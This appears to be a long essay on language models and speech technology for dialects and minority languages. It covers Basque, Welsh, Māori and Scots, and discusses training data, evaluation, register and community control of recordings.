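Rewriting text by hand is slow and expensive, so researchers have started to use language models for it. Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri (2026), in *Physical Commonsense Reasoning for Lower-Resourced Languages and Dialects*, needed a Western Basque version of 356 short stories that test whether a model understands everyday physics. In one story, someone heats a glass of water in a microwave and the water gets cold. Linguists had translated the stories from Italian into standard Basque, deliberately leaving out dialect words. The 70-billion-parameter version of Latxa then rewrote them in the Western dialect.

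Many of the model's changes were right. The standard "atea ireki du" ("has opened the door") became "atie zabaldu dau", with a Western verb and Western forms of the other two words. "Aterkiarekin" ("with the umbrella") became "aterkixegaz". But the model also turned "tomate" into "totame" and "mugikorra" ("mobile phone") into "mobillora", neither of which exists in Western Basque. Some sentences had a subject ending that the verb didn't allow, or a singular verb where the plural was needed. The researchers found no such patterns in dialect corpora and attribute them to the model. A linguist who checked the text found that invented words made up a very small part of it.

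The researchers chose Western Basque partly because Latxa drifted towards it in early trials. They infer that Basque models' training data lean heavily towards Western. The classifier figures can't confirm this because they don't separate the dialects. A plausible reason for the imbalance is that Western Basque has its own written standard and news sites. Central features may also be harder to notice because standard Basque already contains many of them.

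The researchers then tested several models on the standard and Western stories. Llama 3.1 correctly judged whether a story was possible 84.8 per cent of the time in standard Basque and 74.2 per cent in Western. Latxa dropped only from 81.5 to 80.3 per cent. The researchers conclude that training on Basque makes a model more robust to dialect. However, the test favours Latxa, which wrote the Western text and is unlikely to be confused by its own spellings and inventions. The smaller version of Gemma 2 also dropped only slightly, from 66.0 to 64.6 per cent, although it had no extra Basque training and no part in writing the stories.

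Bengoetxea and colleagues tested whether native speakers accept the text as Western Basque. They had Latxa produce a second Western version with a prompt that no longer invited non-standard spelling. Two translators who speak Western Basque, one from Oñati and one from Elorrio, then compared 540 pairs of sentences drawn from the standard version and the two Western ones. For each pair they chose the sentence closer to Western Basque, or answered "both" or "neither". They never chose a standard sentence over a rewritten one. They judged the version whose prompt invited non-standard spelling the most Western, closely followed by the other. The translators' agreement was 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

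The two versions may have come out close because the prompts were so similar. Both prompts contained the same example of a rewritten story, which used non-standard spellings such as "jun" for "joan" ("gone"). The example also used the Western auxiliary verb "dauz" in one copy of a sentence and the standard "ditu" in another, although the prompt required identical translations.

The judges' choices are a lenient measure, because a sentence needs only one Western ending to be closer to the dialect than its standard original, even with a "totame" in it. Nobody asked the judges whether a sentence was correct or whether their neighbours would say it, though they noted several errors anyway. The model left some sentences unchanged, such as "Koldo esnatu da" ("Koldo has woken up"), so they had no dialect features. The judges also disagreed about what counts as Western. One treated "heldu" ("arrive")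 as a sign of the dialect and the other didn't.

Latxa's Western Basque is therefore closer to a translation than to a sample of how people talk. Its vocabulary and endings are mostly Western, but the stories and much of the phrasing come from a standard text that was itself translated from Italian. A Western speaker telling the same story might order the words differently, leave things out or choose another verb. The example in the prompt also gave the model one spelling of one local pronunciation to copy. Such text can still help test whether a model handles unfamiliar endings, but it is weaker evidence of how well the model would understand someone from Biscay. Mire and colleagues found that reward models reacted differently to AAVE produced by rules and AAVE written by people, which is a reason for caution here.

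The risks grow if developers train on such text. Bengoetxea's thesis plan, published in November 2025, proposes to generate dialect training data automatically and test the resulting models on text that native speakers have rewritten. The plan lists "bias toward overly standardized forms" as a problem to discuss. The human-written test set is an important safeguard, because a test generated by the same model as the training data would count that model's mistakes as correct. A general dictionary wouldn't catch those mistakes either, since it lacks both "totame" and "berbie", and people use only one of those words.

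The online archive Ahotsak has better evidence of how people speak. It holds thousands of video interviews with Basque speakers of different ages, labelled by place of origin. Developers could compare Latxa's sentences with what people from Oñati or Elorrio say in the recordings, but many of the interviews still have no transcript.

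## Welsh models, official Welsh and everyday speech

Unlike Basque speakers, who can write and talk in the same standard, Welsh speakers share only a written one, with roots in the Bible translation of 1588. Each region speaks its own Welsh, and an organised attempt to teach a common spoken form largely failed. About 850,000 people in Wales speak the language, according to Bangor University's *Reaching Across the Isles*. The Welsh parliament and public bodies produce a great deal of text in Welsh, including legislation. Most of it is formal, so developers can collect official Welsh far more easily than the Welsh that people use with friends.

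### North and south, formal and colloquial

Northern and southern Welsh speakers differ in sounds, grammar and common words. Milk is "llefrith" in the north and "llaeth" in the south, and "now" is "rŵan" in the north and "nawr" in the south.

Welsh also varies by formality, because formal writing keeps grammar that people seldom use in conversation. "I don't know" is "nid wyf yn gwybod" in a formal document and "dw i ddim yn gwybod" in speech. The formal version puts "nid" before the verb to make it negative, while the spoken version puts "ddim" after the subject.

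Both divides affect the phrase "I am". *The National Corpus of Contemporary Welsh* (Knight, Morris and colleagues, 2020) describes a collection of more than 11 million words of speech, writing and online text. It lists "Yr wyf i" and "Rwyf i" as the formal written forms, and "Rydw i", "Dw i", "Rwy", "Wy" and "Fi" among the spoken ones. "Dw i" is the usual northern form, though many southerners use it too, while "Rwy" and "Wy" are mostly southern. Novelists use such forms to show where a character comes from, so written Welsh isn't always formal.

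The corpus team told its transcribers to pick the closest spelling from an agreed list, which grew as new spoken forms turned up. It linked all the forms of "I am" so that one search would find them. More than 180 people worked on the transcripts, and the team had to guard against any tendency among them to fall back on formal Welsh. Each transcriber passed a test first, and the team checked a quarter of the work. Without these checks, the transcripts would probably have been more formal than the speech.

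### Cymraeg Byw

In the 1960s, education specialists developed Cymraeg Byw ("Living Welsh") for learners, to try to bridge the gaps between literary and spoken Welsh and between regional dialects. Learners who had studied literary Welsh often couldn't talk to their neighbours. The designers chose forms close to speech, avoided many that belonged to one region, and published the result in booklets for teachers. A learner would say "Rydw i", which is less formal than "Yr wyf i" but fuller than "Dw i".

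Schools and adult classes adopted Cymraeg Byw, but it never became everyday speech. It left out the regional differences that speakers hear in almost every sentence, so learners sounded as if they came from nowhere in particular. In Haugen's terms, it went through selection and codification but didn't win acceptance outside the classroom. Unlike Basque speakers before Batua, Welsh speakers already had a formal language for schools, news and offices and used their dialects for everything else, so they gained little by changing. Course writers went back to regional forms, and the National Centre for Learning Welsh now publishes northern and southern versions of its course books. "Rydw i" survives in school materials and semi-formal writing.

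A language model that mixes northern, southern and formal Welsh could produce something similar by accident. Nobody would have chosen the forms or written them down in a booklet, so teachers and users would find it harder to dispute them.

### Where the models' Welsh comes from

UK-LLM, a project led by University College London, announced a Welsh model in 2025 with NVIDIA and Bangor University. The team continued training two of NVIDIA's open models on Welsh. To get enough text, it used two other language models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-R1, to translate English training sets with more than 30 million entries into Welsh.

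Bangor's linguists help check these translations and test how the model handles Welsh consonant mutation. Gruffudd Prys, who heads Bangor's Language Technologies Unit, said on Audit Wales' podcast *Artificial Intelligence* that the unit has just over a dozen staff. At one entry a minute, reading 30 million entries would take 500,000 hours, so the linguists can check only a small sample.

The other model, Jupiter-N, came out in April 2026. The British company Locai Labs built it from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, which officially supports seven languages but not Welsh (Drayson, 2026, *Jupiter-N Technical Report*). The new training data included three Welsh datasets.

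| Welsh data for Jupiter-N | Examples | Tokens (millions) | Source of the Welsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceedings of the Senedd, the Welsh parliament | 19,600 | 7.2 | Professional translators |
| Legislation | 17,900 | 2.6 | Professional translators |
| Chat instructions and answers | 20,000 | 35.9 | Qwen 3.5, translating from English |

The parliamentary and legal sets contain matching passages in English and Welsh. Drayson turned them into translation exercises, half in each direction. Training adjusted the model only on its answers, so the exercises with English answers gave it no practice in writing Welsh. The chat set has far more tokens, and its answers are in Welsh, so it probably supplied most of the model's practice in writing Welsh.

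Models learn formal Welsh from the official texts. Drayson considers the parliamentary record natural, discursive prose, but warns that a model trained on parliamentary and legal text may do worse on colloquial Welsh. Even the Welsh instructions in the translation exercises use the polite "cyfieithwch" ("translate"), never "cyfieitha", which a speaker would use with a friend.

The chat set's level of formality is harder to establish. Drayson asked Qwen 3.5, a model from Alibaba, for accurate and fluent translations, but didn't specify formal or colloquial Welsh, or a northern or southern form. Qwen's choice between "Rydw i" and "Dw i", or "llaeth" and "llefrith", therefore depended on its training. A reasonable guess is that it wrote neutral written Welsh with English sentence patterns. Locai Labs has published the data, so anyone could check by counting the forms.

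The translated chat also seems to have raised scores more than the parliamentary and legal texts did. Before training the 120-billion-parameter model, Drayson tried mixtures of data on a 4-billion-parameter version. The small model initially scored 29.25 per cent on a Welsh multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It scored 30.75 per cent after training that included the parliamentary and legal texts, and 37.5 per cent with the chat added. Drayson changed other settings between runs, so the data may not explain the whole difference.

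The full model's score rose from 56 to 61.25 per cent on the same 400-question test (21 more correct answers) and from 54 to 72 per cent on a 50-question science test (nine more). If the two models' answers were independent, chance alone would produce gaps this large about 13 and 6 per cent of the time, respectively. Because both scores rose, the model probably did improve, but by an uncertain amount.

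Drayson calls this a gain in Welsh fluency, but the model only had to answer multiple-choice questions. It could get full marks and still write to a teenager in the formal style of legislation. Drayson reports no test of register, and in *Jupiter-N-120B*, the notes published with the model, Locai Labs warns that the model's Welsh has had no extensive human review.

Bangor has a test closer to everyday use, which checks how models say "yes" in Welsh. Welsh has no single word for it, and the right one depends on the verb in the question. "Oes" answers "is there?", while "ydw" answers "are you?". Prys reported that OpenAI's models had been tested on this and that Anthropic's Claude got it almost perfectly right, better than many Welsh speakers. The test measures grammar that matters in conversation, but a model could pass it and still be too formal.

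Researchers could test register by asking a model to write the same news as a council letter and as a text to a friend in Caernarfon, in the north-west, then counting forms such as "Yr wyf" and "Dw i" in each. Speakers from the area could judge whether the text message sounded local. The national corpus could supply real messages for comparison, since its plan set aside a fifth of its 10 million words for online language and text messages, and two-fifths for speech.

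### Word-for-word and tidied transcripts

Prys described the same problem in speech recognition. For "ti'n gwybod" ("you know"), Bangor's transcribers have recorded a dozen or more spoken forms. They write what they hear, including repeated words, to train the recogniser. A normaliser program then edits the result to read more like subtitles.

techiaith's *whisper-large-v3-ft-verbatim-cy-en*, from the name under which Bangor's unit publishes its tools, is a word-for-word recogniser fine-tuned on spontaneous speech as well as people reading aloud. One sample output, without a filler sound and an interjected "Ie" ("yes"), runs "yn y pum mlynadd dwitha 'ma ti 'di bod drw dipyn felly do". It means roughly "in these last five years you've been through quite a bit, haven't you?"

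A tidied version in more formal Welsh might be "yn y pum mlynedd diwethaf yma rwyt ti wedi bod drwy dipyn felly do". It spells five words differently from the recogniser's transcript and adds one, "rwyt". If the speaker said exactly what the recogniser wrote, the transcript has no errors when scored against a verbatim record of the speech. Scored against the tidied version, it has six errors in 14 words, a word error rate of 43 per cent.

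On Bangor's own test set of spontaneous speech, the recogniser had a word error rate of 28.99 per cent and a character error rate of 10.27 per cent. Very roughly, then, a third of the letters in each wrong word were wrong on average. Some of these errors may be alternative spellings of a spoken form, but a missed mutation would also change only a letter or two.

Bangor's small recogniser for phones and other devices has higher error rates. techiaith's *Kaldi / Vosk Welsh Speech Recognition* gives results for two releases, numbered 2503 and 2607.

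| Test recordings | Release 2503 | Release 2607 |
|---|---|---|
| Bangor's transcript bank, spontaneous speech | 46.03 | 40.23 |
| Lleisiau Arfor, spontaneous speech | 54.45 | 55.99 |
| Common Voice, read aloud | 51.08 | 45.52 |
| Average | 50.52 | 47.25 |

The average improved by 3.27 points, but the error rate on Lleisiau Arfor ("Voices of Arfor") rose slightly. Arfor is a group of western counties where Welsh is strong, so the recogniser may be getting no better at the kind of speech that matters most to those communities. The model's notes describe the dialects in both sets of spontaneous speech only as "mixed" and give no separate figures for north and south.

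The small recogniser can write only 62,392 words, all taken from its training transcripts, so it will never produce a local form that those transcripts lack, however clearly someone says it. Whisper builds words from smaller pieces, so it can write forms that were not in its training data.

Another Whisper-based recogniser from Bangor University has an average word error rate of 20.29 per cent across four test sets. It transcribes both Welsh and English, and the average appears to include both, so the figure isn't evidence that this recogniser is better at Welsh than the word-for-word one.

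The best transcript depends on its use. Prys pointed out that viewers from another region may struggle to read dialect on screen. S4C, the Welsh-language television channel, could reasonably use less formal subtitles for its youth programmes than for the news, even when both show the same interview. Courts and health services may need to know exactly how somebody said something. It makes sense to store the word-for-word version, since a program can tidy it later but can't recover the speaker's words from a tidied transcript.

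Transcribers also have to decide whether a Welsh speaker's "actually" should keep its English spelling or become "actiwali", although many people already accept "rili" for "really". Bangor publishes its transcripts, and AI companies can train on them, so these decisions can affect how other models write Welsh. Prys has found that large models already understand dialect forms fairly well, so the official register of much Welsh text may not stop them from understanding colloquial Welsh, even if it affects what they write.

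### "Correctly and naturally"

The Welsh Language Commissioner regulates how public bodies and some other organisations use Welsh. More than 130 of them have to follow legal rules called Welsh language standards, and the Commissioner applies the principle that they must treat Welsh no less favourably than English. In 2025 the Commissioner's office published an AI policy, *Artificial Intelligence and the Welsh language*.

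One of the Welsh Language Commissioner's principles is that AI systems should use Welsh "correctly and naturally" and meet high language standards. The principle is meant to help organisations apply their legal duties, not to replace those duties. The Commissioner declines to define the phrase in detail because the right Welsh depends on the context, the purpose of the service and what users expect. Organisations could have competent Welsh speakers review the output, compare it with recognised standards or their own guidelines, and collect feedback from users.

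The Commissioner also wants AI to avoid "unnecessary formality" while keeping standard or professional Welsh where appropriate, and wants training data to include varied styles, registers and communities. These requests are compatible if each service uses the register that suits it, but organisations must then work out which register that is.

In a Welsh chatbot for booking health appointments, "Yr wyf i" ("I am") would sound stiff to many patients, while others might find "Dw i" too casual. "Rydw i" is a compromise, as it was in Cymraeg Byw. A health board in the north could use "rŵan" for "now", but a national service would have to pick one form, alternate, or follow whichever form the patient used. Following the patient sounds natural, but the chatbot would need to do it consistently and handle patients who mix forms.

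The board also has to decide what counts as a mistake. A professional translator might mark "rili" as an error, while a 20-year-old reviewer might not notice it. Unless the board settles such cases in advance, the chatbot's score will depend on who reviews it. The board could treat a wrong mutation as an error, a southern word in a northern service as a question of style, and an invented medical term as serious enough to stop the launch.

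The Commissioner's three suggested checks can also give different results. Guidelines and dictionaries mostly describe written Welsh, so checking output against them will tend to favour formal forms. Prys said many spoken forms are missing from the word list behind Cysill, Bangor's spelling and grammar checker, and that such a standard is unsuitable in some contexts. User feedback could favour simpler language, but learners might prefer the forms in their course books to those of older speakers in the same town. The board has to decide whose opinion matters most for each service.

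The board would need to choose which voices the chatbot must understand. The Commissioner lists voice systems that work well only in English as likely to break the standards. Its examples don't cover a system that understands northerners but not southerners. Error rates could differ by region, as they do in Irish, so the board should test each region separately instead of relying on one score for Welsh.

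The Commissioner encourages public bodies to share documents as training data where the law and ethics allow. This would increase the supply of reliable Welsh, but most of what they can easily share is policies, letters, minutes and translations. Conversations with patients would be more varied but are private. If organisations follow the advice on sharing more readily than the advice on variety, models will get even more of the formal Welsh they already have.

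### Sixteen children's voices

Some children who can't speak use a device that reads out the words they select. Until 2023, those in Wales had to choose between children's voices with English or Scottish accents and Welsh-language voices that sounded adult. On 24 November that year, the Welsh Government (2023) announced that it had paid for 16 new voices. Eight are in Welsh and eight in English, and each set includes northern and southern accents, boys and girls, and children and teenagers.

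The speech company CereProc built the voices, and Bangor University found the Welsh speakers to record and supplied linguistic information. Jeffrey Morris, who led the project for the health service, said in the university's *Welsh Children to get advanced AI synthetic voices* that development costs had kept companies from prioritising dialects. Few children need each voice, so a company has little commercial reason to make a southern Welsh one for a teenage girl. A public buyer could require both northern and southern accents in the contract.

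The government set a linguistic target by deciding what to buy. It recognised two accents without choosing one as the national voice, but left out the variation within each half of the country. A child from Pembrokeshire has the same choice of southern accents as one from Cardiff, although people in the two places speak differently. The voice determines only the accent, so whoever writes the phrases on the device still has to choose "llefrith" or "llaeth". A southern voice that asks for "llefrith" would sound wrong to the child's family.

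Rebecca Meyrick, whose daughter Lina uses the service, said a voice that matched a child's Welsh identity was the missing puzzle piece. In these announcements, neither the government nor Bangor reported tests with listeners, so it is unclear how local the voices sound to people from each region.

### Deals with AI companies

The Welsh Government has set no comparable target in its published accounts of its deals with companies that build language models. It worked with OpenAI on how GPT-4 handled Welsh, according to its review of its technology plan, and then announced a data partnership with the company in June 2024 (*ChatGPT learns Welsh*, 2024).

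By July 2026 the Welsh Government (2026) was describing that partnership in the past tense. The government had shared resources it had funded, and OpenAI had used AI to transcribe Welsh handwriting for a project with the National Library of Wales. Anyone can use the resources for free, including OpenAI. This helps small and large developers, but it also makes it harder for the government to get a company to support particular dialects in return for data.

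Microsoft has added Welsh to its AI assistant, Copilot, and worked with the government on live interpretation in Teams meetings. When the Commissioner wrote the 2025 policy, users still had to set a Teams transcript to either Welsh or English. In July 2026 the minister responsible for Welsh told the Senedd that Wales was the first place where Teams could transcribe both languages in one meeting. The Welsh Government (2025), which updates its language technology page as projects develop, reports that the minister was also writing to large technology companies about the next steps.

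The Welsh Government's newest partner is Cosine, a London company building a model called Lumen. Stubbs (2026), in *Welsh Government partners with AI firm to advance Welsh-language AI*, reported on 11 September that the government would provide data, resources and expertise. The government's own page describes a smaller role, in which the government will "signpost" Cosine to resources that are already public. Peters (2026), in *Wales is trying to teach AI to speak Welsh. Again*, noted that the agreement came two years after a similar one with OpenAI.

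The government's summary of the Cosine deal mentions neither dialect nor register. The company's likely customers could lead it to prioritise formal Welsh. Cosine's *Building Lumen Sovereign* (2026) lists banks, defence firms and telecoms companies among the partners helping to design its model for critical sectors. A bank needs accurate Welsh for contracts and complaints, but it must also understand a customer who phones from Llanelli and says "Wy" instead of "Yr wyf i".

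## Māori speech technology under community control

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in Kaitāia, in the far north of New Zealand, belongs to five local tribes and decides who may use its recordings and for what purpose. The Welsh Government, by contrast, lets anyone, including OpenAI, use the language resources it has funded. ABAIR, a university project, also works closely with Irish-speaking communities, but Te Hiku's engineers work for the tribes whose elders they record.

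The Māori language declined rapidly between 1900 and 1950, and efforts to revive it have grown since the 1970s. Duncan, Leoni and colleagues estimate in *Fit for our purpose, not yours* that about 71,000 people speak it very well and 190,000 can hold a conversation.

### From a radio archive to a recogniser

Te Hiku started as a radio station in 1990. According to *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022), one of its programmes interviewed elders on many subjects, mainly so that listeners could hear how they spoke. At a meeting in May 2013, elders and other native speakers confirmed the station's mission to nurture and spread the Māori language "unique to the homelands" of the Far North. By 2017 staff had digitised thousands of hours of recordings, but transcribing them by hand took too long, so they decided to build a speech recogniser.

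The team recorded elders first because it most wanted to transcribe their speech, but it needed far more data, so it ran a public campaign that also drew learners, children and middle-aged people. In ten days more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, providing more than 300 hours of speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. In 2019 the government awarded Te Hiku $13 million to develop the work further.

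The first recogniser was trained on nearly 400 hours of speech. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training data later grew to about 5,000 hours and the word error rate fell from 27 to 10 per cent. The team also changed the recogniser's design, so the extra data may not explain the whole improvement. The data also includes New Zealand English, which the recogniser now handles too, and one update alone added 930 hours of it. The model has 120 million parameters, about a thirteenth as many as the largest Whisper model.

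Te Hiku also reports 92 per cent accuracy for Māori and 82 per cent for speech that mixes Māori and English. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (May 2026) repeats both figures, but the 92 per cent figure dates from 2024 or earlier. Outsiders can't check these figures because Te Hiku keeps its test recordings private.

### The kaitiakitanga licence

Te Hiku Media considers itself the guardian of the recordings, not their owner. Guardianship, or *kaitiakitanga* in Māori, carries duties to the people in a recording and to their ancestors and descendants. Te Hiku has written these duties into a licence for each tool. The *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the service that lets other software use the speech recogniser, the *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License* covers a transcription website, and a third licence covers Rongo, a pronunciation app.

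The first clause of the recogniser's licence keeps guardianship of the tool with Te Hiku. Other people may use it if their intentions fit Māori customs and values, but they must first sign a legally binding agreement (Kukutai, 2024, *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data*).

The second clause forbids certain uses, which Kukutai lists as surveillance, tracking, building collections of Māori data, mining Māori data, and anything that conflicts with Māori data sovereignty, the principle that Māori should govern data about themselves. The ban on building collections most directly affects other speech models. Without it, a company could use Te Hiku's recogniser to transcribe years of Māori radio and train a rival model on the transcripts.

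Under further clauses, anyone who submits a recording to the recogniser or the transcription website remains its guardian and decides whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service. Rongo processes speech on the user's device and collects nothing unless the user chooses to share it. If the user shares a recording, Te Hiku becomes the guardian of the recording and of the scores the app gave it, and may train its models on both.

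The licences allow Te Hiku to use shared Rongo recordings only in ways that fit Māori values and help to revive, preserve and promote the language. Te Hiku doesn't publish everything because, according to the licences, most Indigenous people lack the resources to profit from open data, so open access would mainly help others.

The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published in 2019, address similar issues for Indigenous peoples everywhere. They complement the earlier FAIR principles, which encourage researchers to make data easy to find and reuse.

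| CARE principle | What it asks for | Closest match in Te Hiku's licences |
|---|---|---|
| Collective benefit | The people whom data describe should gain from them | Te Hiku may use shared Rongo recordings only for the language and in line with Māori values |
| Authority to control | Indigenous peoples should govern their own data | Te Hiku or the person who uploads a recording remains its guardian |
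| Responsibility | Data users should show how their work supports the people concerned | Users must have intentions that fit Māori customs and values |
| Ethics | Data users should limit harm, including from future uses | Te Hiku bans surveillance and tracking and can revise the terms |

Of the CARE principles, the published licences match responsibility least well. Under CARE, data users should account for what they have done, but the licences mainly prohibit certain uses. The signed agreement may go further.

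The licence also has limited legal force. New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty, and its Privacy Act doesn't recognise collective rights, so Te Hiku depends largely on contracts. A contract doesn't bind a company that never signed it and found its Māori recordings elsewhere.

### The dispute over Whisper

OpenAI released Whisper in September 2022, after training it on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. Chandran (2023) reported in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* that this included 1,381 hours labelled as Māori. That was 0.2 per cent of Whisper's data, but more than three times what Te Hiku had used for its first recogniser. Whisper also covers Hawaiian, a related language, and Keoni Mahelona, one of Te Hiku's leaders, is Hawaiian.

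Four members of the Te Hiku team published their objection in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). Their main question, quoted by the technology blogger Willison (2023), was who had given the developers access to Indigenous data and the right to build something new from it and release the result to everyone. Putting a programme online lets people listen to it, but doesn't show that the speakers agreed to let a company train a model on their voices.

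The dispute continued on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In a discussion titled *Māori language governance & removal*, the user mmitchell proposed that Whisper's developers consult Māori and retrain the model without their language. Another user, sanchit-gandhi, replied that only OpenAI had the data, so nobody else could retrain it. Mahelona wrote that Te Hiku wasn't asking for the data, only for an account of what it was and how OpenAI got it. OpenAI took no part in the discussion.

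sanchit-gandhi also suggested a way to switch Māori off. Whisper first predicts a label for the language and then writes the words, so a developer can set the probability of the Māori label to zero. But a test by researchers at the University of Waikato suggests that this wouldn't fully work. In *Māori Data Sovereignty in AI Development*, they played the phrase "ngā tama a Rangi" ("the sons of Rangi") to a later version, large-v3. The model labelled the recording as English and still wrote "Ngā tama ārangi", which is nearly right. Blocking the label also does nothing about what the model has already learned.

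That later version shows that OpenAI didn't drop Māori after the complaint. The Waikato researchers thought its Māori transcripts were so good that they didn't try to improve them, though they had tested only a few recordings. It is also unclear how much of the 1,381 hours was Māori. The researchers found that much of the supposed Māori text in C4, the web collection, was mislabelled, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether the same is true of Whisper's audio.

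Some Hawaiian speech researchers have chosen to build on Whisper. In *Mai Ho'omāuna i ka 'Ai* (2024), Chaparala, Zarrella and colleagues, including researchers at the University of Hawai'i at Hilo, trained a separate language model on about 1.5 million words of Hawaiian and used it to choose between Whisper's possible transcripts, which improved the results. People who want to keep a language alive can therefore disagree about whether to use a model built the way Whisper was.

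### Which Māori the recogniser learned

Te Hiku once held back an update to its speech recogniser because of a problem with a dialect. Native speakers in the Far North often pronounce "wh" as "h", so "whakarongo" ("listen") sounds like "hakarongo", while many other speakers use an "f" sound. Earlier versions had handled both pronunciations, which are spelled the same way.

The update was meant to stop the recogniser losing words when a new person started talking. It lowered the word error rate, but the recogniser also began to spell some Far North words as they sounded. "Whakamua" ("forward") became "haka mua", which makes no sense. The recogniser also confused "ko" and "kua", which can both mark tense. Leoni and colleagues were willing to release a version that confused those two words, because either could be grammatical, but not one that failed on the speech of their own tribes.

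A developer who looked only at the error rate would have released the faulty version. The team suspected that the 930 hours of English had caused the problem, because an "h" sound in English usually corresponds to a written "h". They solved it by adding about 90 hours of regionally varied recordings from the public campaign and more than 500 hours of artificially mixed Māori and English. They added both at once, so it is unclear which one helped.

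Te Hiku's test set, Te Taumata, has about 10.5 hours of speech from 37 people, some of them speaking English. The part Te Hiku values most, "Native Sound", has four speakers born before 1930 who learned Māori at home with little influence from English. Other parts cover younger people who learned Māori as children, people who learned it later, and conversations that switch between Māori and English. If the two younger groups have six speakers each, the totals for men and women imply that three of the four elders are men.

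One later version of the recogniser was more accurate on the elders' speech but slightly less accurate on younger first-language speakers and on mixed conversations. Duncan and colleagues considered the loss acceptable because the community's priority is to restore the elders' way of speaking. But they also say that younger first-language speakers and second-language learners are the largest groups and the most likely to use the technology.

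The choice makes sense for transcribing an archive of elders but is harder to defend for dictation, where a 25-year-old from an immersion school needs the software to understand ordinary speech. For Rongo, the effect depends on which pronunciation the app treats as correct. If the standard is the speech of Far North elders, learners from other regions could lose marks for pronouncing words as their grandparents do, much as Gaeltacht speakers did with Lane's Irish scorer.

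Duncan and colleagues acknowledge that the test set favours Far North speech and plan to add other dialects. Some speakers in the Bay of Plenty say "n" where others say "ng", and southern Māori uses "k" in place of "ng". The terms RNZ, the public radio broadcaster, announced for a project with Te Hiku included a review of how well the tools handled dialect.

Under community control, the people who decide whose Māori to follow are now speakers who know the dialects and answer to their neighbours. They caught an error that an outside company would probably have missed. But they represent five tribes, and no other tribe could have stopped an update over its own "ng". Even within the five, 84 per cent of members live outside the Far North, so many of them may hear and speak a different kind of Māori.

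Taiuru (2021) argues in *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences* that no single body can speak for all Māori, because each tribe and sub-tribe is independent. Taiuru rewrote Te Hiku's licence in separate versions for tribes, sub-tribes, families and other groups. These versions let people copy and share data freely but not sell it or use it commercially, and their terms are looser than Te Hiku's.

A newer project applies the same idea to a synthetic voice. Te Taka Keegan, a researcher at the University of Waikato, has kept the voice private and is talking to Waikato, Maniapoto and Raukawa, the tribes of the speaker it is based on, about becoming its guardians. This makes clear who has authority over each voice, but a national service would need agreements with many tribes, and a tribe without money or engineers might never get a synthetic voice. Keegan's project relies on a year of computing donated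 by a company.

### Does closed data keep Māori out of everyday products?

The main objection to Te Hiku's approach is that most people use Google, Apple and OpenAI products, which will handle Māori badly if the best recordings stay private. Scoop reported that Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, criticised global companies' Māori pronunciation in 2024. His criticism lends the objection some support, because those companies can't learn from Te Hiku's recordings without its permission. Te Hiku's public funding strengthens the objection, because the government's stated aim for the 2019 grant was that all New Zealanders could use Māori with their devices, according to Scoop's *Te Hiku Media awarded $13 million for language platform*.

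Closed recordings may also hold back other Māori projects. The Waikato researchers wanted a language model under Māori control, but they had to rely on sources such as Wikipedia, old newspapers, government documents and text from Google Translate. One of their translation models wrote "tngata" for "tāngata" ("people") because it couldn't produce the long vowel. Te Hiku does share some material, and the researchers used part of its hosted collection of parliamentary debates.

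Jones replies that the bigger problem is the lack of proficient Māori speakers among the people who build the tools, which more data wouldn't fix. This can lead to flawed test data, as in FLEURS, the public test collection. Duncan and colleagues found only four Māori speakers in it, two of them with poor pronunciation. One reader says "haehae" where the sentence has "hiahia" ("want").

Whisper also weakens the objection, since it learned Māori without Te Hiku's help. Keeping data private therefore doesn't keep the language out of big products, though those products may handle it less well. Privacy also leaves Te Hiku with more to bargain with than the Welsh Government has. Kirikowhai Mikaere, who works on data policy for tribal leaders, similarly said in RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025) that Māori data sovereignty was "really not about restriction".

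Companies can also work with a Māori institution without getting a whole archive. In July 2026, *Google Maps Learns to Speak Te Reo Māori with Greater Accuracy* (Tukaki, 2026) reported that Google had worked with the Māori Language Commission, a national public body, to improve how Maps pronounces Māori place names. Place names are a small part of a language, but even they raise the question of dialect. If Maps uses one pronunciation for everybody, somebody has to decide whether the "wh" in a Far North name should be pronounced "f", as most speakers say it, or "h", as the people who live there do.

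## Scots and Greenlandic text written by outsiders and machines

Unlike Te Hiku, which knows whose Māori its recogniser learned from, developers of multilingual language models usually don't know who wrote the pages they collect. In small languages, many of those pages come from Wikipedia, which has more than 340 active language editions that anyone can write for. An American who didn't speak Scots wrote more than 20,000 articles for the Scots edition. In the Greenlandic edition, people published machine translations that often made no sense, and in 2025 Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, decided to close the edition.

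### When a thousand pages are half the data

*FineWeb2* (2025) describes a collection of web text in 1,868 combinations of language and script, excluding English. In 1,320 of them, or about 70 per cent, more than half the documents came from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia, judging by their web addresses. The count doesn't separate the two. Only 474 combinations had more than 1,000 documents, so someone who added 1,000 pages to any of the other 1,394 would have written at least half of that collection. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss open model, lists 428 million documents in German, where the same 1,000 pages would be about one document in 428,000.

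Pre-training teaches a model the proportions of its data, so that writer's spellings and mistakes would have as much influence as everyone else's writing combined. The translators of the Welsh Bible were also a small group who shaped a language, but they knew Welsh, and their readers took up the written norm over generations. A model learns a norm as soon as a developer trains it, whether or not any speaker has accepted that norm.

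Wikipedia also influences which other pages developers keep. The FineWeb2 team set the thresholds for several quality filters by measuring Wikipedia articles in each language. It also required every page to contain at least two of the language's most common words, drawn from reference texts that included Wikipedia. Some Wikipedia editions contained so much English that English words got onto the common-word lists, which the team had to correct. Errors in a small Wikipedia can therefore affect how developers filter everything else in the language.

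### The Scots Wikipedia

Scots is a close relative of English, with its own dialects and a long literature. In August 2020 a Reddit user pointed out that one editor in the United States, who didn't speak Scots, had written much of the Scots Wikipedia. The editor had started in 2013, at age 12 according to the technology news site DIGIT, and had become an administrator of the edition.

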